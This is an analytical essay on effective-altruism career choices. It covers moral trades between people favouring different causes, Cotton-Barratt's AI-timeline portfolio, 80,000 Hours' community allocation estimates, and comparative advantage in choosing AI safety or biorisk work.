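Norms can solve a prisoner's dilemma when people play it repeatedly. 80,000 Hours drew on tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran in 1980, in which computer programs played the game many times. The highest-scoring program, tit for tat, cooperated first and then copied its opponent's previous move. Reputation can have a similar effect in a close community, because people hear how someone treated others. But Ann will choose a career only a few times, and her choice earns her a reputation for cooperating only if people know why she stayed. This supports Denise's advice to tell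 people publicly when one is working outside one's top cause.

80,000 Hours also recommended a more modest compromise, in which someone who thinks AI safety is more effective might still take an opportunity to have a big impact in global health. Suppose you value one option at 10 units and another at 11, while other members value them at 30 and 10. 80,000 Hours thought it was often best to take the first option, because the others' opinion is evidence that you may have underrated it, and because choosing it earns goodwill that may lead to favours later. You would give up only 1 unit out of 11. The advice to help others when you give up little doesn't apply to Ann, who would be cutting the value of her own work from 2,000 to 10.

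### Trades that are hard to undo

Even if Ann and Ben found each other, they would need to trust each other for a long time. Ord distinguished factual trust, the belief that the other person is keeping their side of the deal, from counterfactual trust, the belief that they wouldn't have done the same thing anyway. Paul can ask to see Victoria's donation receipts, and stop being a vegetarian if she stops giving. This turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one, so both have a reason to keep cooperating.

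Careers make factual trust easier because it is hard to hide where you work, but they make the deal much harder to end. A commenter on Denise's post imagined Allison going into biorisk in exchange for Bettina working on animal welfare. After some years, each might have skills and contacts of little use to the cause she favours. If Bettina then pulled out, Allison couldn't easily go back. It would be worse if one had gained operations experience, which is useful almost anywhere, while the other had become an expert in a field she didn't prioritise. The commenter advised people to trade only with someone who would lose about as much as they would by withdrawing.

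Counterfactual trust also gets weaker over longer periods. Ord thought moral trades were easiest to trust over a period such as a year, and between friends or people of known character. Allison may be fairly sure that Bettina would otherwise work on AI next year, but neither of them can know what Bettina would have been doing in ten years, and Bettina has already changed her mind about causes once.

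### Following the crowd

Under Denise's norm, people cooperate without a particular partner, in the hope that others will do the same. One commenter called this unilateral talent trading and opposed it, arguing that working on a cause draws attention to it and makes it seem more valuable to the rest of the community. People who work outside their top cause could make popular causes more popular, whether or not those causes deserve it. The community's supposed priorities may also differ from its members' average view, and are easier to influence through advertising. The commenter recommended accepting only explicit trades between two people, on favourable terms.

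Another commenter suspected that more people worked on AI safety without ranking it first than worked on international development without ranking it first. If this guess was right, talent was moving mostly toward AI safety, and people who ranked development first were getting little in return. Being open about one's ranking would help here too, since others would be less likely to assume that people rank the cause they work on first.

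### Would it be better to argue?

The commenter who had worked in public health suggested that Allison and Bettina discuss the causes instead of settling for a trade. Each thinks she has the better arguments, so each can hope to persuade the other or find out that she was wrong. Many people in the community, including the commenter, had changed their minds about causes. Someone replied that the suggestion was "unreasonably idealistic".

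Allison and Bettina have a reason to try persuasion first. Pelc observed in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?* (2025) that moral traders would each prefer the other to share their views, whereas people who trade berries benefit from having different tastes. If Bettina convinced Allison about AI, they would produce 10 + 3 = 13 units of AI work, compared with 10 after a swap. Allison would also be working on something she believed in, and neither would have to monitor the other. But they would produce no animal work, which is a loss if Allison's original view was right. A trade is most useful when they have discussed the question thoroughly and still disagree.

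### Has anyone traded careers?

Neither Denise nor the commenters reported a case of two people agreeing to swap causes. The split between Todd and Matt comes close, but both were supporting the same organisation. A talent trade is harder to arrange than the two-friends case that West considered rare, because each person's skills must also be better suited to the cause the other ranks higher.

Even donation trades seem uncommon. In 2018, one of Denise's commenters described them as fairly limited. A 2025 forum question, *Trade between altruists with different AI timelines*, proposed that Bob, who favours global health, give to AI safety until about 2030. If no existential catastrophe had happened by then, Alice would give a larger sum to global health, with interest. The poster asked whether any initiative arranged such trades, and a reply suggested using financial markets instead.

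People have set up markets for some other moral trades. Ord described websites that let supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes in the 2000 US presidential election. A vote swap is over in a day, so it avoids most of the problems of swapping careers.

People may be more willing to make moral trades than the rarity of such trades suggests. Before the 2024 presidential election, Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans on trades between opponents on party politics or reproductive rights. In the political version, a Democrat and a Republican would each redirect a planned donation to a neutral cause, such as an animal shelter. Large majorities were open to such deals. Their main practical worry was whether they could trust the other side, followed by discomfort with treating beliefs as something to trade. People with stronger views were less willing, and those who judged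 actions by their consequences were more so. Both findings could apply to effective altruists. But redirecting one donation is a much smaller commitment than changing careers, so the survey is weak evidence about whether Allison and Bettina would go through with their trade.

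## The case for staying outside AI safety work

Someone who ranks AI first may have reasons to work on something else even without a trading partner. Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave several in a talk to members of the community. He assumed for the talk, and found plausible, that people's biggest effects are on the long-term future, that AI might be the most transformative technology ever developed, that it could arrive within a few decades, and that people can influence how it develops. He thought it would be a mistake for most people who agree with all this to quit their jobs and work on AI safety, although people sometimes conclude that all of them should.

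### Four timelines

One of his reasons was that nobody could be confident when transformative AI would arrive, and the most useful work depends on the date. He described four scenarios:

| Years until transformative AI | What he thought would help |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Helping people who already have influence; it is too late to start a degree and a PhD |
| 10–25 | Building careers, networks, institutions and academic fields |
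| 25–60 | Laying solid foundations for technical research and governance, even if this is slow |
| More than 60 | Building broad institutions that help later generations deal with whatever they face |

People have different leverage over these scenarios. Cotton-Barratt used "leverage" to mean roughly how much a year of someone's best efforts would change the outcome if the scenario came about. Multiplying leverage by probability gives expected impact. Suppose a government official thinks AI is twice as likely to arrive in 10 to 25 years as in under 10. She should still prepare for the shorter timeline if her leverage over it is more than twice her leverage over the longer one. A first-year student with the same beliefs may have almost no leverage over the next few years and should plan for later.

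Cotton-Barratt preferred to spread the community's effort across the scenarios as a portfolio rather than have everybody pick the one with the highest product, because the best opportunities run out as people take them. He thought each project should focus on one main scenario but avoid doing harm in the others. For example, if people announced that AI was definitely five years away and it took 25, many listeners would stop paying attention long before it arrived.

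He also applied comparative advantage across generations. If AI is many decades away, people nearer the time will see the concrete problems more clearly. People today are better placed to start communities and institutions, which grow over time.

He advised individuals to ask themselves whether they could seriously be professional safety researchers, and to check with others, since people vary in self-confidence. He expected that most members would never have the specialised skills that technical safety research requires. Those members could instead fund the research, help build institutions for the longer timelines, or prepare for the possibility that one of his assumptions was false.

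Funding safety research is a way of working on AI, and so is much of the institution-building. The talk therefore gives most people a good reason not to become safety researchers, but a weaker one to avoid working on AI altogether.

### How much of the community should work on the top problem?

The 40% that 80,000 Hours suggested for the top area was part of a fuller estimate:

| Area | Share of the community |
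|---|---|
| The most effective area | 40% |
| The next one or two areas | 23% |
| Global priorities research, which compares causes | 12% |
| Neglected areas that might become top priorities | 15% |
| Areas with a high probability of success | 10% |

80,000 Hours said these numbers could easily go up or down by 10 points or more. They are based on the assumption that each area can absorb similar amounts of work, and disagreement about priorities would spread people out further. The figures may date from September 2018, when 80,000 Hours first published the article, or from a later revision, since 80,000 Hours lists an update in February 2023.

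Communities have reasons to spread out besides diminishing returns. If somebody discovers an important new problem, everyone else can act on the discovery, so information is worth more to a community than to one person. 80,000 Hours suggested devoting 5 to 30% of the community's resources to gaining information, or 150 to 900 people out of 3,000 dedicated members. Visible successes in areas such as global health also improve the community's reputation. Expertise takes years to build, so starting early in several fields leaves more options open. Gavin and Jan similarly argued in *We can do better than argmax* (2022) that giving massive resources to the top-ranked option is a poor way to run a community, because choosing the top option works only for allocating marginal resources.

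But a target of 40% is a reason to avoid AI only if the area already has that share. 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimated that spending on AI risk was $40 million in 2019, about 10% of the community's total. Global health received $185 million, or 44%. If AI was the top area, its share should have been about four times as large. These are extremely rough estimates, and people may have been distributed differently from money. Still, 80,000 Hours thought the community was probably not yet close to its ideal allocation, and that working on the top areas would be most effective until it was. In those years, the portfolio approach gave people who suited AI work more reason to join than to stay away.

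### The doctor who chose biorisk

The main documented example of someone using the argument to choose work outside AI is Greg Lewis, a doctor. Lewis had researched for 80,000 Hours how many lives a doctor saves, and concluded that he could do more good outside clinical practice. According to Todd, Lewis thought that AI risk might be the higher priority in general, but that as a doctor he had a comparative advantage in public health. He took a master's degree in public health, then worked on biorisk, the danger of catastrophic pandemics, including engineered ones. Few other researchers in the community were qualified doctors, and work on pandemics benefits from connections with public health. 80,000 Hours wrote that comparative advantage was one reason for his choice "among other important factors".

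A forum commenter also reported working in biorisk because of comparative advantage, while thinking AI was the bigger problem. This may be a second case or another account of the same one.

The physician who commented on Ben Todd's talk had met several other physicians who thought AI safety was the most urgent cause. Some had retrained as AI safety researchers, and others had stayed in health-related fields. The commenter said that many things besides impact probably influenced their choices, such as their attitude to risk, their aptitude for AI research and their personal circumstances.

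This is very little evidence. It consists of one named person, whose story comes mainly from the organisation promoting the argument, and an unknown number of physicians whom one commenter remembered meeting. Neither account compares what people achieved with what they would have achieved in the other field, so we can conclude that some people took the argument seriously, but not that they were right to.

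### How much better would the doctor have to be?

The rule for choosing between research and outreach also applies to choosing between AI safety and biorisk. One unit is a typical worker's yearly output in a field. If a unit of AI safety work is worth 5 times as much at the margin as a unit of biorisk work, a doctor should choose biorisk only if she would produce more than 5 times as many units there as in AI safety.

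Suppose she has 20 years left to work and would be twice as productive as a typical biorisk researcher. She would produce 2 × 20 = 40 units in biorisk. If she retrained for four years and then reached 80% of a typical AI safety researcher's output, she would produce 0.8 × 16 = 12.8 units. The ratio of her biorisk output to her AI output is about 3.1, so she should retrain. If she would reach only 40% of typical output, her AI output falls to 6.4 units and the ratio rises to 6.25, so she should stay in biorisk. Few people could predict their output in an unfamiliar field accurately enough to tell these two cases apart.

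The 5 is also easy to get wrong because it refers to the value of one more worker, not the size of the risk. The commenter who worked in biorisk thought that AI might be even more important and biorisk even more neglected. If so, the value of one more worker could be fairly similar in the two fields. The commenter would still tell a versatile person to look into AI first, but thought that a modest difference in skills or temperament could make biorisk the better choice. Someone who chose biorisk for that reason would also be less likely to lose motivation, since they would think their work was very good, if not quite the best.

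The argument weakens when someone thinks one cause is vastly more valuable than others. Many people prioritise AI because the future could contain enormous numbers of people, so even a small reduction in the risk of extinction might outweigh any help for those alive now. On this view, AI work might be worth 1,000 times as much as work on animal welfare. To justify staying, an experienced animal campaigner would then need to be more than 1,000 times as productive in her own field as in AI. She might be if she had no aptitude for any kind of AI work. But she could still donate, and if her donations funded even a hundredth of a typical safety researcher's work, she would need to be 10 times as productive as a typical animal campaigner (1,000 × 0.01).

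Biorisk avoids this problem only if it threatens the long-term future on roughly the same scale as AI. Someone who cares almost entirely about extinction, and thinks a pandemic is very unlikely to kill everyone, may also find AI work hundreds of times as valuable as biorisk work.

### Current members or future ones?

Doctors may be rare in the effective altruism community today but common in ten years, so a doctor who compares herself only with current members may misjudge her long-term comparative advantage. A forum commenter illustrated this problem with three people. C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research. Operations is the higher priority, so C does that and D does research. Then E, who is better than C at operations, joins. C should now be doing research, but has spent years on operations and finds it hard to switch.

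Suppose there is one post of each kind, D produces one unit a year in either, and a unit of operations counts double. Before E arrives, C in operations and D in research produce 1.5 × 2 + 1 = 4 units a year, compared with 1.75 + 2 = 3.75 if they swap. Once E takes over operations, the community would produce 0.75 more units a year with C in research instead of D. C's choice of operations therefore gains 0.25 units a year before E arrives and loses 0.75 a year afterwards. It is the better choice overall only if the wait for E is more than three times as long as the rest of C's career after E arrives.

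The commenter concluded that people should consider their comparative advantage over a whole career, and suggested that they compare themselves with the wider world. One reply agreed that the wider world might be a reasonable proxy for the future community. Another pointed out that better operations work in the meantime also has value, and that current needs may be a passable guide because future needs are so hard to predict.

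The choice of comparison group can reverse the advice about whether to work on AI or biorisk. One commenter thought the community probably wanted 5 to 10 times as many people working on AI as on biorisk, and put the existing ratio of talent at more than 10 to 1. On those estimates, someone equally suited to both should choose biorisk. But the commenter noted that most universities have about as many biologists as mathematicians and computer scientists, so a growing community might attract them in more equal numbers. If a community with 100 people suited to AI and 10 suited to biorisk gained 50 of each, the ratio would fall to 150 to 60, or 2.5 to 1, and the community would be short of people for AI.

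This argument treats every biologist as a potential biorisk specialist, which is doubtful. 80,000 Hours also expected the community to become more like the general population, but drew the opposite conclusion, listing knowledge of biorisk among the skills worth learning because they are rare in the population. That seems more plausible, since few biology courses train people to prepare for the worst possible pandemic.

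Some people may belong to both the effective altruism community and the AI safety community, which complicates the comparison. 80,000 Hours suggested that such people compare themselves with members of each, giving more weight to the community that shares more of their aims and responds more to what they do. A doctor who could easily be the only physician at an effective altruism meeting might find several others at a biosecurity conference.

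### After the turn to AGI

In *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), 80,000 Hours announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go safely. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. 80,000 Hours called it plausible that leading companies would develop AGI within the next decade, and gave a date of 2030 in the EA Forum version of the announcement.

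On the forum, 80,000 Hours said it still didn't think everyone trying to maximise their impact should work on AI. But it planned to do little or no research on other careers, and saw room for a separate organisation to advise people on biosecurity. One critic took the change to mean that 80,000 Hours thought the comparison of causes was finished. Arden Koehler, of 80,000 Hours, replied that people and organisations have always had to choose some intermediate goal on the way to doing good.

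An organisation can specialise in AI without implying that all its readers should. Cotton-Barratt said that comparative advantage applies to organisations as well as people. But if the main source of career advice covers mostly one field, readers will learn less about the alternatives, including those that might suit them better.

In 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* archive still highlighted the 2018 article on comparative advantage. The organization's article on coordination still says that someone with a medical background is plausibly among the best placed to work on pandemics, even if they think AI is more pressing.

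Shorter timelines make AI work more urgent, but they also leave less time to retrain. If only the next five years matter, the doctor in the earlier example would produce 2 × 5 = 10 units in biorisk, compared with 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 units in AI after four years of retraining. To justify the move, a unit of AI work would have to be worth more than 12.5 times as much as a unit of biorisk work, up from about 3.1 times.

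Some AI work takes less than four years to learn. If she could start on AI policy after six months at half a typical worker's output, she would produce 0.5 × 4.5 = 2.25 units. Her ratio would be about 4.4, so she should switch if AI work is worth 5 times as much. Cotton-Barratt's point about specialised skills therefore matters less to people who can contribute through policy or communications.

Todd made a similar point about timing in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice* (May 2026). He argued that AI research and development could be automated within a few years, bringing rapid social change and greater risks. But he didn't think everyone had to bet on the shortest timeline, since a new graduate and a senior government official have very different leverage. Cotton-Barratt said something close to this in 2017, but the timelines have shifted since then. Someone who took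 his advice for the 10-to-25-year scenario and started a computer science degree that year might only now be finishing a PhD.

A writer on the forum has argued that too many people have moved into AI and too few into biosecurity, partly because AI work has higher status and is better for careers. The writer recommended that the next three to five ambitious people who are undecided between the two choose biosecurity, even if they have no background in biology. The writer thinks the field has funding and a clear plan, which includes protective equipment for essential workers and ways to clean indoor air, but lacks entrepreneurial people who can run big projects. AI has a greater shortage of people with specific skills, such as machine learning, communications or diplomacy.

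This argument differs from the one that persuaded Lewis, who had an unusual qualification for biorisk. An undecided generalist may be about equally productive in either field, so biosecurity is the better choice only if additional work there is worth more. The 2019 figures slightly support the idea that biosecurity was short of people. It received $41 million, about the same as AI, when the commenter thought AI had more than 10 times the talent. But some of that money may have paid for people outside the community, and the figures are now old.

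Someone replied to the writer that the imbalance had other causes. Biosecurity has few good routes into work on the worst cases, largely because people in the field worry about spreading information that could help an attacker. The argument that a pandemic could cause human extinction is also less compelling. The writer accepted both points, but thought few people in the community now focus on extinction and ignore other catastrophes.
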